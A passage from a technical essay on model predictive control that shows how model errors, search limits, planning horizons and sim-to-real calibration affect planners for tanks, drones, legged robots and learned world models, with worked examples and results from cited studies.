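| 0.9 | 10 steps | 9% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 99% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 999% | 91% |

In the case that reaches the bound, the real environment gives the full reward forever, while the model has a 1 percent chance at each step of entering a state that gives no reward and has no exit. Few plants are like that. If the model of the tank's heater is wrong, the forecast error under steady heating levels off at ten times the one-step error, because the tank keeps losing heat to its surroundings.

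The lemma compares one rule in two worlds, whereas a planner uses the model to pick its rule. Lobel and Parr show that the resulting loss can be twice the bound, because the model may put the best rule's value too low and the chosen rule's value too high. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) contains a similar argument for a program that simulates several candidate actions and takes the best. The program's forecasts can be off by up to the horizon times the one-step error, plus any error in judging the outcome. It still picks a best action if every worse action falls short by more than twice the total error. A planner only has to rank its plans correctly, so a large error that affects them all equally does no harm.

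### Longer plans from less data

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, tested what happens when a planner with an estimated model looks further ahead. They generated 1,000 random problems, each with 10 states and two actions per state, where each action had its own probabilities of leading to five possible next states. For each problem they built a model by trying every action in every state 2, 5, 10 or 20 times and counting the results. They then computed the exact best plan for the model under discount factors from 0 to the true value of 0.99, and measured how well each plan did in the model and in the true problem.

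As the planner looked further ahead, its plans kept improving when judged inside the model, but in the true problem they improved at first and then got worse. The best planning horizon was shorter than the problem's real horizon, and it grew with the amount of data. A model built from two tries of each action could include at most two of that action's five possible results, and the long plans depended on which two had happened to come up.

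Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, the same fault that makes an overly flexible curve follow the noise in its data. A planner that considers only the next reward has the same best plan whatever the transition probabilities are. As it looks further ahead, more plans could be best under some set of probabilities, and with 10 states and two actions at least 256 of the 1,024 possible plans eventually could be. Errors in the model can then make more plans look best. Jiang and colleagues also proved a bound on the loss with two terms, one that shrinks as the planning horizon grows and one that rises with it. The bound is very loose. With 20 tries per action and a planning discount of 0.9, it exceeds the largest loss that these problems allow, so it explains why the loss can fall and then rise as the horizon grows, but not how large the loss is.

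The random problems are tiny and lack the structure of a real plant. But optimizer error can't explain the result, because the optimizer found the exact best plan every time. A wrong goal can't explain it either, because the longer plans were closer to the real objective than the short ones.

Practice in reinforcement learning has moved the same way. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some methods simulate fewer than 10 steps in a learned model because its errors compound. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that learns how much the model's errors accumulate around each state and plans further ahead where the model is accurate. It learned more efficiently than fixed-horizon or model-free methods.

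### How searching harder can make things worse

An optimizer takes the plan with the best score in the model. Some plans score well because they are good and others because the model overrates them, and the optimizer cannot tell which. Picking the highest score therefore favors plans the model overrates, even when the optimizer works correctly. Suppose a planner compares plans that are in fact equally good, and the model's errors follow a bell curve. On average, the model will overrate the best-scoring of 10 plans by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error, and the best-scoring of 1,000 by about 3.2.

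If the plans really are equally good, this only makes the forecast too hopeful. The real result suffers when the errors are largest among plans that are bad. Give the tank a safety switch that cuts the heater off whenever the controller asks for more than 20 units. The engineer ran the plant test between 0 and 20 units, so the data contain no sign of the switch, and nobody entered the limit in the controller. The model is exact in the tested range. Starting from 2 degrees, the controller looks one step ahead:

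| Inputs searched | Input chosen | Forecast temperature | Actual temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 0 to 40 | 40 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 0 to 100 | 82 | 10.0 | 1.8 |

Widening the search improves the forecast each time, but the first widening ruins the actual result. Feedback doesn't correct this. In the last row the tank ends 8.2 degrees below the forecast, so with that error carried forward the controller next commands the maximum of 100 units, and the switch trips again.

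This is the difficulty noted earlier with replacing the optimizer and keeping the model. The upgrade results in a loss here, although the wider search would have been harmless with a correct limit of 20 units. Limits set at the edge of the tested range are therefore an easy safeguard.

A milder version of the same problem occurs in refineries. Many controllers first calculate the plant's most profitable steady state, which becomes their target. One product did this with a linear program, whose best answer always lies at a corner where limits meet. Qin and Badgwell report that model error and noise can shift the limits slightly at every step, so the best corner, and therefore the target, keeps changing. The typical fixes are to smooth the measurements or penalize movement of the target, but both slow the controller's response to real disturbances.

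### Planning with doubt about the model

Giving a planner several models, usually called an ensemble, can make it more careful. An engineer fits each model to a slightly different sample of the data, or starts each fit from a different point, and scores every plan in all of them. The models agree where the data are plentiful and tend to disagree elsewhere, so the planner can use disagreement as a warning.

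Suppose three flexible models of the tank with the safety switch all fit the test data well. For 20 units of heat they forecast 3.7, 3.8 and 3.9 degrees, and for 82 units they forecast 2, 6 and 10. Averaging the forecasts doesn't prevent the mistake, because 6 is better than 3.8 and the planner would still choose 82 units. An uncertainty penalty lowers an action's score when the models disagree, and its size is one more weight that somebody has to choose. If the planner subtracts one standard deviation, 82 units scores 6 − 4 = 2 and 20 units scores 3.8 − 0.1 = 3.7, so it safely chooses 20 units. If it subtracts half a standard deviation, the scores are 4 and 3.75, so it chooses 82 units and trips the switch again.

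An ensemble also cannot reveal an error that all its members share. Three linear models with heater coefficients of 0.099, 0.100 and 0.101 would forecast 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 degrees for 82 units. The forecasts agree closely because all three models extrapolate the heater's behavior in the test. Ensembles also slow the search, since the planner has to simulate each plan once per model.

Control engineers use a related approach called robust design. They put a bound on the model's error and choose a controller that works for every plant within that bound. Matni's *What do we know about learning and the Linear Quadratic Regulator?* describes joint work with Mania, Tu, Recht and Sarah Dean that applied this approach to a simulated row of three servers. Without control, each server drifts about 1 percent further from its proper temperature at every step and slightly warms its neighbors. A model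 that puts this drift a few percent too low predicts that the servers cool by themselves, so a controller designed to limit the use of cooling may supply too little. Matni's slides report that controllers designed straight from the fitted model would "melt" the servers 10 percent of the time. The team instead estimated how wrong the model might be, for instance by bootstrapping (refitting it to many resampled sets of data), and designed for that range of error.

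Caution reduces performance when the model is already good. Mania and colleagues compared the two approaches on linear plants and found that the bound on the robust controller's loss grows in proportion to the model error, while the bound for the controller that treats its model as exact grows with the square of the error. The robust guarantee holds for larger errors, though, so it is more useful when data are scarce.

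Of the commercial linear MPC packages that Qin and Badgwell surveyed, only Honeywell's automatically tuned the controller to allow for model error. The engineer entered estimates of the model's uncertainty, and the software chose the tuning with the best worst-case performance. Users of the other packages varied the model's gains and response speeds in simulation and checked that the controller still performed acceptably.

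Aspen Target has a safeguard against forecast errors outside the range of its training data. Its plant model adds a neural network to a linear model to capture the nonlinear part of the output. Beyond the training range, a network of this type flattens out, so its forecasts stop changing when the input changes. A planner that relied on such a forecast would treat a valve with a strong effect as if it had none. The confidence index described earlier guards against this by gradually reducing the network's contribution until only the linear model is left. Aspen Target also uses measurements to adjust the model's gain as well as its bias, which addresses the kind of error that upset the heated tank, although Qin and Badgwell thought the benefit of this feedback scheme had yet to be demonstrated.

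The fallback model comes from the same plant test as the network, so it contains no more information about conditions outside that data. For the tank with the safety switch, a linear model would predict 10 degrees for 82 units of heat, and the planner would choose that setting.

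## When the optimizer is the limit

The failures in the previous section all started with a wrong model. Other controllers have a good model but still plan badly because the search takes too long or stops at a poor plan. These cases count against the strong reading, which holds that a better planner adds little.

In drone racing, for example, a quadrotor has to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. Engineers know the basic equations of its motion well, but *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) reports that finding the fastest trajectory from the full equations takes hours of computing, so a team can do it before a race but not during one. The paper tests two controllers that work around this. One follows a trajectory computed beforehand. The other replans in flight, but along a path calculated for a point mass, a much simpler object.

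### Why some plans are harder to find

How hard the search is depends mostly on the kind of problem the model creates. A linear model with a quadratic cost leads to the quadratic programs described earlier, where a solver that keeps improving its plan ends up at the best one. The same is true of linear programs, which have linear costs. *Mixed-Integer vs. Continuous Model Predictive Control for Binary Thrusters* (2026) describes a controller that can solve a linear program more than 100 times a second.

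With a nonlinear model, a plan can be better than all similar plans and still be far from the best. Suppose a pillar stands in a drone's way, and passing it on the left adds 1 meter to the flight while passing on the right adds 3. An optimizer that starts with a plan on the right will tighten the curve until it runs right beside the pillar, then stop, because any small change would lengthen the path or hit the pillar. Starting each search from the previous plan, as many MPC controllers do, saves time but tends to keep the drone on the side of the first plan.

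Nonlinearity alone does not make a search slow. *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025) describes a controller that plans in real time for a four-legged robot and a humanoid, using the MuJoCo simulator as its model. The controller uses a standard method closely related to the sequential quadratic programming described earlier.

On-off decisions cause a different problem, because each one doubles the number of possible schedules. Suppose the heater in the earlier tank can only be off or supply 20 units. Over 20 steps it has 2²⁰ possible schedules, or about a million, and a second on-off heater raises the number to about a trillion. Most solvers use branch and bound to avoid trying them all. The solver first lets each switch take any value between off and on, which gives an easier problem whose best solution is at least as good as any real schedule. It then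 fixes one switch, solves again, and drops any branch whose solution is already worse than a schedule it has found. This can remove nearly all the schedules, but *Learning to Solve Parametric Mixed-Integer Optimal Control Problems via Differentiable Predictive Control* (2025) warns that the work may still grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

*Reducing Combinatorial Redundancy in Mixed-Integer MPC via Ranking-Based Feasible-Set Restriction* (2026) reports solution times for a controller of a reconfigurable battery, tested over a standard driving cycle. The median solution took 219 milliseconds, but one in twenty took more than a second, and the worst search went through 1,763 branches. Ranking the options and letting the solver choose only from a restricted set cut the median to 59 milliseconds and the 95th percentile to 75, and no search needed to branch. The gain was mainly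 in speed. The slower controller always had a permitted action to apply, but it often could not prove within the time allowed that the action was the best.

The thruster paper shows the same gap on a single machine. If the controller treats each thruster as either on or off, a solver can often find a good 20-step plan fast enough to replan ten times a second. The version that runs more than 100 times a second is faster because it lets the thrusters take values between on and off.

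In-between values then have to be rounded to on or off, and simple rounding can go badly wrong. To hold the tank at 10 degrees, the easy version of the problem runs the heater at half power at every step. Rounding up leaves the heater always on, so the tank heads for 20 degrees, and rounding down lets the tank go cold. Alternating between on and off keeps the temperature between about 9.5 and 10.5 degrees. *Modeling and Mixed-Integer Nonlinear MPC of Positive-Negative Pressure Pneumatic Systems* (2025) penalizes in-between values in the plan, so that rounding changes less, and then solves again for the remaining inputs. *Towards Real Time Control of Water Engineering* (2025) describes fixing most of the on-off decisions in advance and leaving only a few for the fast calculation.

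Contact between bodies combines these difficulties. A foot one centimeter above the floor exerts no force on it, and still exerts none if the plan lowers the foot by a millimeter. An optimizer that makes small changes therefore gets no sign that reaching the floor would help. When the foot lands, the force appears suddenly. Each foot's contact is also an on-off decision, so four feet have 16 combinations, and ten steps in a row give 16¹⁰ sequences, again about a trillion.

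*RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) sorts existing methods into three groups. Some fix the contact sequence beforehand and optimize only the motion and forces. Others search over sequences and motion together, which is often too slow for real time. Contact-implicit methods describe contact without switches, usually by loosening the rule that a force acts only when the foot touches the ground. They often need a good first guess and mostly run offline. *GPU-Accelerated Continuous-Time Successive Convexification for Contact-Implicit Legged Locomotion* (2026) plans contacts for every link of the robot, but demonstrates this on robots that move in two dimensions.

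### Why the horizon is finite

The optimizer also limits the horizon, because every extra step adds unknowns to the search. Qin and Badgwell note that a linear quadratic controller with an infinite horizon and a perfect model stabilizes any reasonable linear plant, provided that its objective penalizes every input. MPC must also handle constraints, so it has to search for its plan over a finite horizon. If that horizon is too short, the plant can become unstable even if the model is exact.

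Plants that first move the wrong way show this best. Cold water fed into a boiler, for example, can collapse steam bubbles and lower the water level before raising it. Here is an invented plant that behaves similarly:

y(k+1) = 2·u(k−1) − u(k)

A steady input of 1 eventually brings the output to 1, but any rise in the input lowers the output for one step. Suppose the target is 1, the input can range from −10 to 10, and both input and output start at zero.

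A controller that looks one step ahead chooses an input of −1, which brings the output to the target immediately. The next input has to compensate for that −1, so the controller chooses −3, and then −7. The output is exactly on target at all three steps. The fourth step requires −15, but the input is limited to −10, so the output drops to −4, then to −10, where it stays.

Looking further ahead fixes this. Suppose the controller looks N steps ahead and assumes it will hold one input throughout. Minimizing the squared errors then multiplies the input's distance from its resting value of 1 by 2/N at each step. With N = 1 the distance doubles, with N = 2 it stays the same, and with N = 3 it shrinks and the plant settles.

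A terminal cost achieves the same with a short horizon. It charges the plan for the state in which it leaves the plant, as a stand-in for everything beyond the horizon. In this example, the only thing a plan leaves behind is its last input, u. If the controller then went straight to the resting input of 1, the following output would be 2u − 1, which misses the target by 2(u − 1). Adding the square of that error to the one-step objective gives

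V = (2·u(k−1) − u(k) − 1)² + 4·(u(k) − 1)²

The controller that minimizes V multiplies the distance from the resting input by 0.4 at each step. A terminal constraint is stricter because it requires the plan to end in a safe state, which here means choosing u = 1 immediately.

| Step | One step ahead | Three steps ahead, input held | One step, terminal cost | One step, terminal constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
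| 1 | 1.00 | −0.33 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 4 | −4.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 5 | −10.00 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The three controllers that work all accept a bad first step. The model was exact in every column, unlike in the earlier cases, where an inaccurate model made a shorter horizon the better choice.

A terminal constraint can also make the problem impossible to solve if no permitted plan reaches the required state in time. The thruster controllers use a milder constraint, which requires each plan to end in a set of states from which some permitted action always keeps the vehicle inside the set. The next search is therefore sure to have a solution.

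### Simplifying the model to suit the search

In legged robots, a limit on computing can look like a limit of the model. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) describes the usual MPC approach, which treats the robot as a single rigid body and relies on hand-designed gaits. The model includes the forces at the feet but leaves out the motion of the legs. If the engineer also fixes when each foot touches the ground and assumes that the body stays nearly level, the planning problem becomes a quadratic program. Convex planning of this kind produced dynamic gaits on MIT's Cheetah 3 robot, according to *PACE* (2026), a paper on walking under disturbances.

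The block is a rough description of a real robot. The 4-kilogram quadruped in *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) has about 24 percent of its mass in its legs. Engineers have much better models, since any good physics simulator moves each leg separately, but they use the block because the planner has to finish before the robot takes its next step. *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) gives the same reason for the reduced models that many humanoid controllers use. If such a robot stumbles because its planner ignored a swinging leg, an engineer would blame model mismatch, although a faster optimizer could have used a model without the mismatch.

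Modeling contact leads to the same compromise. The planner in *Reduced-Order Model Guided Contact-Implicit Model Predictive Control for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) models the floor as slightly soft, so that forces change smoothly as a foot approaches. In the simulator that stands in for the robot, the floor is rigid. The engineers knew the soft floor was inaccurate but chose it because an optimizer can work with it.

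Sometimes rewriting the equations is enough. Kotecha, Shirwatkar and Kolathaya (2026), in *Data-Driven Physics Embedded Dynamics with Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupeds*, arranged the dynamics so that the planner did not have to invert a matrix. This made planning up to four times more efficient, with very little loss of performance.

Reports that the model was the problem therefore need care when used as evidence for the strong reading. Some of those models were poor because the optimizer could not have used a better one.

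### From planning in motion to training beforehand

Researchers on legged robots have increasingly moved the search off the robot. According to *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024), they did so because methods that planned contacts and motion together gave impressive results in simulation but saw limited use on real robots. Solving nonconvex problems in real time took a lot of computing, contacts were uncertain, and camera images were very hard to feed into the optimization.

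In reinforcement learning, a neural network called a policy turns the robot's measurements into commands for its joints. A training program runs the policy in a simulator, scores the results with a reward, and adjusts the network to favor actions that scored well. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* describes this as shifting some computation from control time to training time.

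A policy can be trained on a large amount of simulation before a robot uses it. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, trained each walking policy on 1.97 billion simulated actions, using 4,096 simulated robots at once. At 50 actions a second, that is about 455 days of walking. The finished network has only three layers of 128 units, so the robot can run it almost instantly. Training can also use a simulator of the whole robot, because the computation doesn't have to finish while the robot is in mid-step.

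Song and colleagues compared this approach with their two planning controllers. All three used the same simple model of the drone, either to plan or to train. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

| Tested on | Following a precomputed trajectory | Replanning in flight | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simple model | 44% | 76% | 100% |
| A more realistic simulation | 0% | 20% | 100% |
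| The real drone | 0% | 50% | 85% |

In the first row, Song and colleagues added a 40-millisecond delay and random changes in thrust and drag, so the row does not show results with a perfect model. When the planners finished in that test, they were slightly faster than the policy, at 4.92 and 5.03 seconds a lap against 5.14. On the real drone, the policy was faster than the planner that replanned in flight, at 5.35 seconds against 5.54.

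Song and colleagues then asked whether reinforcement learning had won simply by searching better. When they trained a policy on the planner's own objective, staying close to a fixed trajectory, MPC followed the trajectory more accurately. The policy did well only when rewarded for progress through the gates. They concluded that reinforcement learning won because it optimized a better objective. This still counts against the strong reading, because the planners' objective was shaped by what their optimizers required. As Song and colleagues explain, optimal control typically needs a continuous and often convex objective, so engineers replace the real task with a trajectory to follow. Reinforcement learning could work on the task directly.

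For legged robots, recent results are more mixed. Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026), in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, kept a model-based controller that could already trot and trained a policy to adjust its footholds, gait timing and body motion. Across a range of simulated disturbances, the combination stayed up 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a purely model-based controller. Adjusting the footholds helped most. Akki, in *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robot Locomotion*, found that a trained policy resisted pushes better but relied heavily on a single joint. MPC recovered faster from stumbles, and the policy did worse on slippery and uneven ground. Akki and Chen (2025) point out that direct comparisons under standard conditions are lacking, so it is hard to say how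 general these results are.

Training a policy doesn't avoid local optima either. Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026), in *MPC-Injection*, report that policies often learn to vibrate their limbs or scoot along on the torso, because these motions earn a high reward even though they aren't a usable gait. They addressed this by mixing examples from an MPC controller into the training data. *Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2026) uses MPC plans to shape the reward during training. The resulting policy handled unexpected weights and pushes on a real humanoid.

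One lasting advantage of planning while the robot moves is that an engineer can change the goal without retraining. According to *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025), a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning is closely tied to its training reward.

### The simulator still has to match the robot

Older planners for legged robots modeled the robot as a single rigid body, while the newer policies were trained in a simulator of the whole machine. Because both the model and the optimizer changed, we can't tell from comparing them how much of the gain came from better search and how much from the fuller model. However, the new search method made the fuller model computationally practical.

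The policy still depends on its simulator. Recht argues in *Reticulating Splines* (2026) that reinforcement learning for robots is still optimal control, since it minimizes a cost subject to the robot's dynamics. The difference is that the simulator computes the equations, so nobody writes them down.

Bjelonic and colleagues trained two policies for ANYmal, a 50-kilogram quadruped. They trained the first in a simulator that used only the robot's design data. When the robot tried to walk forward at 1 meter per second, it became unstable within about three seconds, and the crane holding its safety line had to catch it. For the second policy, they first held the robot in the air, swung its legs at gradually rising speed for about 20 seconds, and recorded the joint positions. They then ran 4,096 simulated copies with different settings to find the 49 numbers that best reproduced the recording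 (inertia, damping, friction and a position offset for each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot). The search took between 10 and 24 hours on one graphics card. With the policy trained using these numbers, the robot walked steadily.

The fit excluded the joint controllers' gains, because scaling the gains, inertia and damping by the same factor leaves the motion unchanged. The undisturbed tank had the same kind of ambiguity.

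The new policy also used 32 percent less energy per distance, but the comparison was with an earlier version of the ANYmal robot, so better identification may explain only part of the saving.

Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, keeping the training algorithm fixed while varying the simulator. They strapped a 4.7-kilogram load to a Unitree Go2, a small commercial quadruped, and identified the robot twice, first from ordinary gaits and then from commands chosen by computer to make the data as informative as possible. They also tried the common alternative, domain randomization, which trains a policy across many random versions of the simulator in the hope that one resembles the real robot. The table shows the error on the real robot as a multiple of the error with an uncalibrated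 simulator.

| Task | Wide randomization | Identified simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Jump forward 0.85 meters | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Jump and turn | 1.40 | 0.37 |
| Follow a commanded velocity | 1.06 | 0.58 |
| Follow a commanded tilt | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Identification cut the error by a quarter to almost two thirds. Wide randomization worsened performance on three of the four tasks. This fits the remark in *FADA* (2026) that it often produces overly cautious policies, though it remains standard practice for humanoids. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Tomar, 2026) reports that a few identification runs closed most of the gap on a simulated pendulum, and that wide randomization was no substitute. Only two numbers were unknown, so this was an easy case for identification.

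A simulator with dozens of unknown parameters can match the recorded data even when its parameter values are wrong. Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, give the example of a mass pushed steadily against damping. More mass with less damping produces nearly the same motion, so the two can't be told apart from the data. Their method designs movements in which each parameter has an effect that changes in the others can't reproduce.

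Shin and colleagues tested their method on a simulated Go2, so they knew the true values of its 50 parameters. A policy from the uncalibrated simulator fell in 22.4 percent of trials. Identification from plain walking data reduced this to 2.6 percent, and identification from the designed movements reduced it to 0.7 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from doing any identification at all. The gain was much smaller on a real humanoid, where the fitted simulator's prediction error fell by 14 percent and control improved only a little. They suspect that too few of the parameters could be identified from the robot's own sensors.

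The simulator must also represent whatever is different about the robot. Dao and Fern tied a spring across one of a Go2's rear legs. In simulation, no adjustment of friction and inertia could reproduce the spring, and policies trained that way did far worse than the original policy. A small neural network that added a correction to the joint's torque could imitate the spring. They fitted this network to less than five minutes of walking on the real robot. The original policy had drifted more than 2 meters in four-second trials and failed completely at walking to one side. After retraining, the drift was under half a meter.

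Recht writes that nobody knows how closely a simulator has to match the real system, and mentions a result on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model did as well as a more accurate one.

Dao and Fern's policy for Digit, a humanoid robot, fell over every time it tried to walk backward, so their recordings contained no backward walking they could use to correct the simulator. Policies retrained in the adjusted simulator fell in the same way.

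## Experiments that keep the planner and change the model

In the Go2 tests, Sobanbabu and colleagues kept the training algorithm and changed the simulator. Researchers can similarly test controllers that plan while they run, by swapping the plant model and keeping the search, objective and constraints fixed. If nothing else changes, any difference in results comes from the model. It is hard to keep everything else the same with models that learn from images.

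### Three kinds of model under one optimizer

In *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics for model predictive control*, Kaiser, Kutz and Brunton compared three kinds of model on four simulated plants, using the same general-purpose optimization routine to plan with each. One model was linear, one was a small neural network, and one was a short nonlinear equation found by sparse regression. Sparse regression starts with a long list of candidate terms, such as products of two variables, and keeps the few that explain the data.

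The simplest plant was a pair of animal populations, predators and prey, that rise and fall in cycles. The controller could add or remove predators and had to hold both populations at a steady balance. Without measurement noise, sparse regression with 14 measurements gave better control than the linear model or the neural network did with any amount of data. The linear model did best with 20 measurements and the network with 1,000. With heavy noise in the training data, sparse regression needed about 200 measurements. On a simulated F-8 fighter, the network was trained on 250,000 data points, while the other two models controlled the aircraft about as well with 10,000.

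The hardest system to control was a simulated HIV patient. Continuous treatment followed by a stop leads to AIDS, so the controller had to switch the drugs on and off until the immune system could cope without them. It measured the patient and chose a dose once a week for 50 weeks. Kaiser and colleagues tried six models. The controller succeeded with a sparse model with all five measurements, a sparse model with only three of them, and a linear model that also used past measurements. It failed with the plain linear model and with a linear model with extra nonlinear terms. With the neural network, it chose constant treatment and failed, even after the team tried larger networks and about 600 different starting conditions.

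Since the optimizer was the same each time, whether the patient recovered depended on the model. But the comparison favored sparse regression, because the true equations of all four plants contain only a few simple products of variables, all of which were on the list of candidate terms. Kaiser and colleagues say that a poor choice of list generally gives a poor model. The method would be harder to apply to a refinery, which has no short equation for it to find.

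The tutorial *SINDy with Control* applies the same approach to a simulated epidemic. The controller adjusted restrictions on contact once a week, looked 14 days ahead, and had to keep infections below 5 percent of the population. The linear model's forecasts were poor and diverged after 150 days. Controllers using the linear and sparse models both kept infections below the limit, but the linear model's controller had a higher cost and imposed less orderly restrictions. It probably stayed below the limit partly because a controller that replans every week hardly needs a forecast 150 days ahead.

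### A pasteurizer with two models

Pasteurization heats a liquid, such as milk, long enough to make it safe. *Deep Koopman Economic Model Predictive Control of a Pasteurisation Unit* (Valábek, Horváthová and Klaučo, 2025) compares two models of a small laboratory unit. The controller set the feed flow, the hot-water flow and the heater's power, and monitored three temperatures. Product that stayed too cool had to be thrown away.

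One model, identified with the standard N4SID method, described the unit with three internal numbers. The other, a deep Koopman model, used a neural network to translate the three temperatures into 26 numbers that change in a nearly linear way, even though the temperatures themselves do not. The planner could therefore treat both models as linear and solve the same kind of quadratic program over a ten-minute horizon. Both models were fitted to the same data, which covered about half an hour. On separate test data, the average forecast error was 0.76 °C for the N4SID model and 0.42 °C for the Koopman model.

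Valábek and colleagues then simulated four hours of operation that began with a cold batch and included a ten-minute pump failure. The total cost fell by 32 percent, from 8.207 euro cents with the standard model to 5.542 with the Koopman model. Almost three quarters of the saving came from wasted product, whose cost fell from 2.74 to 0.80. The cost of electricity fell only from 4.56 to 4.11.

However, the simulated plant was itself a deep Koopman model fitted to the same experiments, and it differed from the planner's model mainly in having a nonlinear last stage. The planner's model therefore resembled the simulated plant more closely than it would resemble a real pasteurizer. The result shows that a better model can produce a large saving with the same planner, but 32 percent is probably too high for the real unit, on which Valábek and colleagues have not yet run the controller.

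### Learned models of simulated robots

Neural-network models became competitive for planning on simulated robots with PETS ("probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling"), which Chua, Calandra and colleagues published in 2018. PETS planned with the cross-entropy method, the sampling search described earlier. Chua and colleagues tested networks that forecast one outcome and networks that forecast a spread of outcomes, each type both singly and in ensembles. Ensembles of spread-forecasting networks did best. Single spread-forecasting networks and ensembles of one-outcome networks were both close behind, and single one-outcome networks came last. The choice of model mattered more than the method of carrying uncertainty forward through a plan.

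Hansen, Su and Wang's TD-MPC2 (2024) took reuse further by learning 104 simulated control tasks with one set of hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. Its 2025 successor, Newt, is a single agent that learned 200 tasks. It takes written instructions, trains first on demonstrations, and then practices on all the tasks together.

These results show that one planning procedure with fixed settings can serve many simulated plants. They are weaker evidence about the model, because training also changes other parts of the system. TD-MPC2 simulates only a few steps ahead, then adds a learned estimate of all later reward. This estimate, called a value function, plays the role of the terminal cost described earlier. TD-MPC2 also learns a policy that suggests some of the plans to try. A good score on a new task could therefore come from the model, the value function or the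 policy. Freezing the value function while swapping the model would not cleanly separate their effects, because the value function takes the model's internal description of the state as input. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) note in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* that TD-MPC2 learns this description jointly with the objective it plans against.

### Planning toward a picture

Other planners learn their models from images or video. An encoder turns a camera picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a predictor forecasts how each action changes them. The user supplies a picture of the goal, and the planner searches for the actions whose forecast features come closest to those of the goal picture, so nobody has to write a reward function.

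The main models learned from very different data:

- DINO-WM (2024) uses DINOv2, an encoder that learned from still images. Only the predictor learns from recordings of the environment it will plan in.
- V-JEPA 2-AC (2025), from Meta, uses an encoder that learned from more than a million hours of video. Its predictor learned from less than 62 hours of recordings of real robot arms. It has picked up and placed objects with a real arm.
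- LeWorldModel (2026) learns its encoder and predictor together from recordings of the task.

In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing only the predictor. They used PushT, in which a simulated pusher slides a T-shaped block to a goal position. They kept the encoder, the tasks and the search the same, and rounded the numbers inside the predictor to fewer and fewer bits. Every search began from recorded demonstrations. The table shows how many of 96 tasks the search solved with DINO-WM and with JEPA-WM, a later model that also uses DINOv2.

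| Precision of the predictor | DINO-WM | JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86 | 85 |
| 6 bits | 57 | 85 |
| 5 bits | 44 | 86 |
| 4 bits | 6 | 67 |
| 3 bits | 0 | 1 |

The same planner becomes useless when its model is bad enough, as the weak reading of the argument about planners would suggest. JEPA-WM also shows that a model can lose a good deal of precision without making the planner perform worse.

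Jia and colleagues also tested V-JEPA 2-AC in a simulated kitchen, against a DINO-WM trained on the same real-robot data. V-JEPA 2-AC solved 80 of 90 short tasks and DINO-WM solved 75, but a robot that stood still solved 69. Most tasks required only a small hand movement. On the 23 tasks that a plan of no movement failed, a search that started from demonstrations solved 12 with either model. Averaging the 30 most similar demonstrations, without any world model, solved 21. This comparison was unequal, because the averaging method used the position where the hand should end up, which the planner didn't have.

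Alrasheed and colleagues changed the encoder and kept the planner. They trained their predictors on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The planner planned five steps ahead. With each of five encoders, it reliably distinguished an expert's next actions from random ones only when the target was five to ten steps away, but the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. V-JEPA 2.1, the 2026 successor to V-JEPA 2's encoder, was the most consistent of the five. A predictor 81 times larger made better forecasts but didn't extend the planner's reliable range. V-JEPA 2-AC showed the same weakness on real-robot recordings that differed from its training data. It favored the recorded actions one step ahead but was close to chance at ten.

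They then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. The planner succeeded 92 percent of the time when the target was five steps away and 41 percent of the time when it was 20 steps away. With the learned model, it had succeeded 40 percent of the time at 20 steps, so perfect prediction added one percentage point. The planner scored each plan by how near it came to the target within five steps, and a useful detour, such as moving the gripper into position before grasping, can score poorly. A short-sighted planner had the same problem in the previous section, with the plant that first moves the wrong way.

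*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared video-generating models under a single planning strategy. Success depended more on how well the video followed the robot's commands than on visual quality. Further training on recordings of actions and their results helped more than switching to a better video generator.

### Better forecasts, worse control

Designers usually train a model to forecast accurately and hope that it will also work well for control. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) called the gap between these two aims objective mismatch, and found that a better score for forecasting one step ahead did not always lead to better control.

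One cause is that the test data may not cover the situations that matter for control. Suppose an engineer scores two models of the heated tank on the undisturbed record from earlier, in which the tank stayed at 10 degrees with 10 units of heat. The true coefficients are 0.9 and 0.1.

- Model A has 0.5 and 0.5. It forecasts 10 degrees every time, so its error is zero.
- Model B has 0.9 and 0.11. It forecasts 10.1 degrees, so its error is 0.1.

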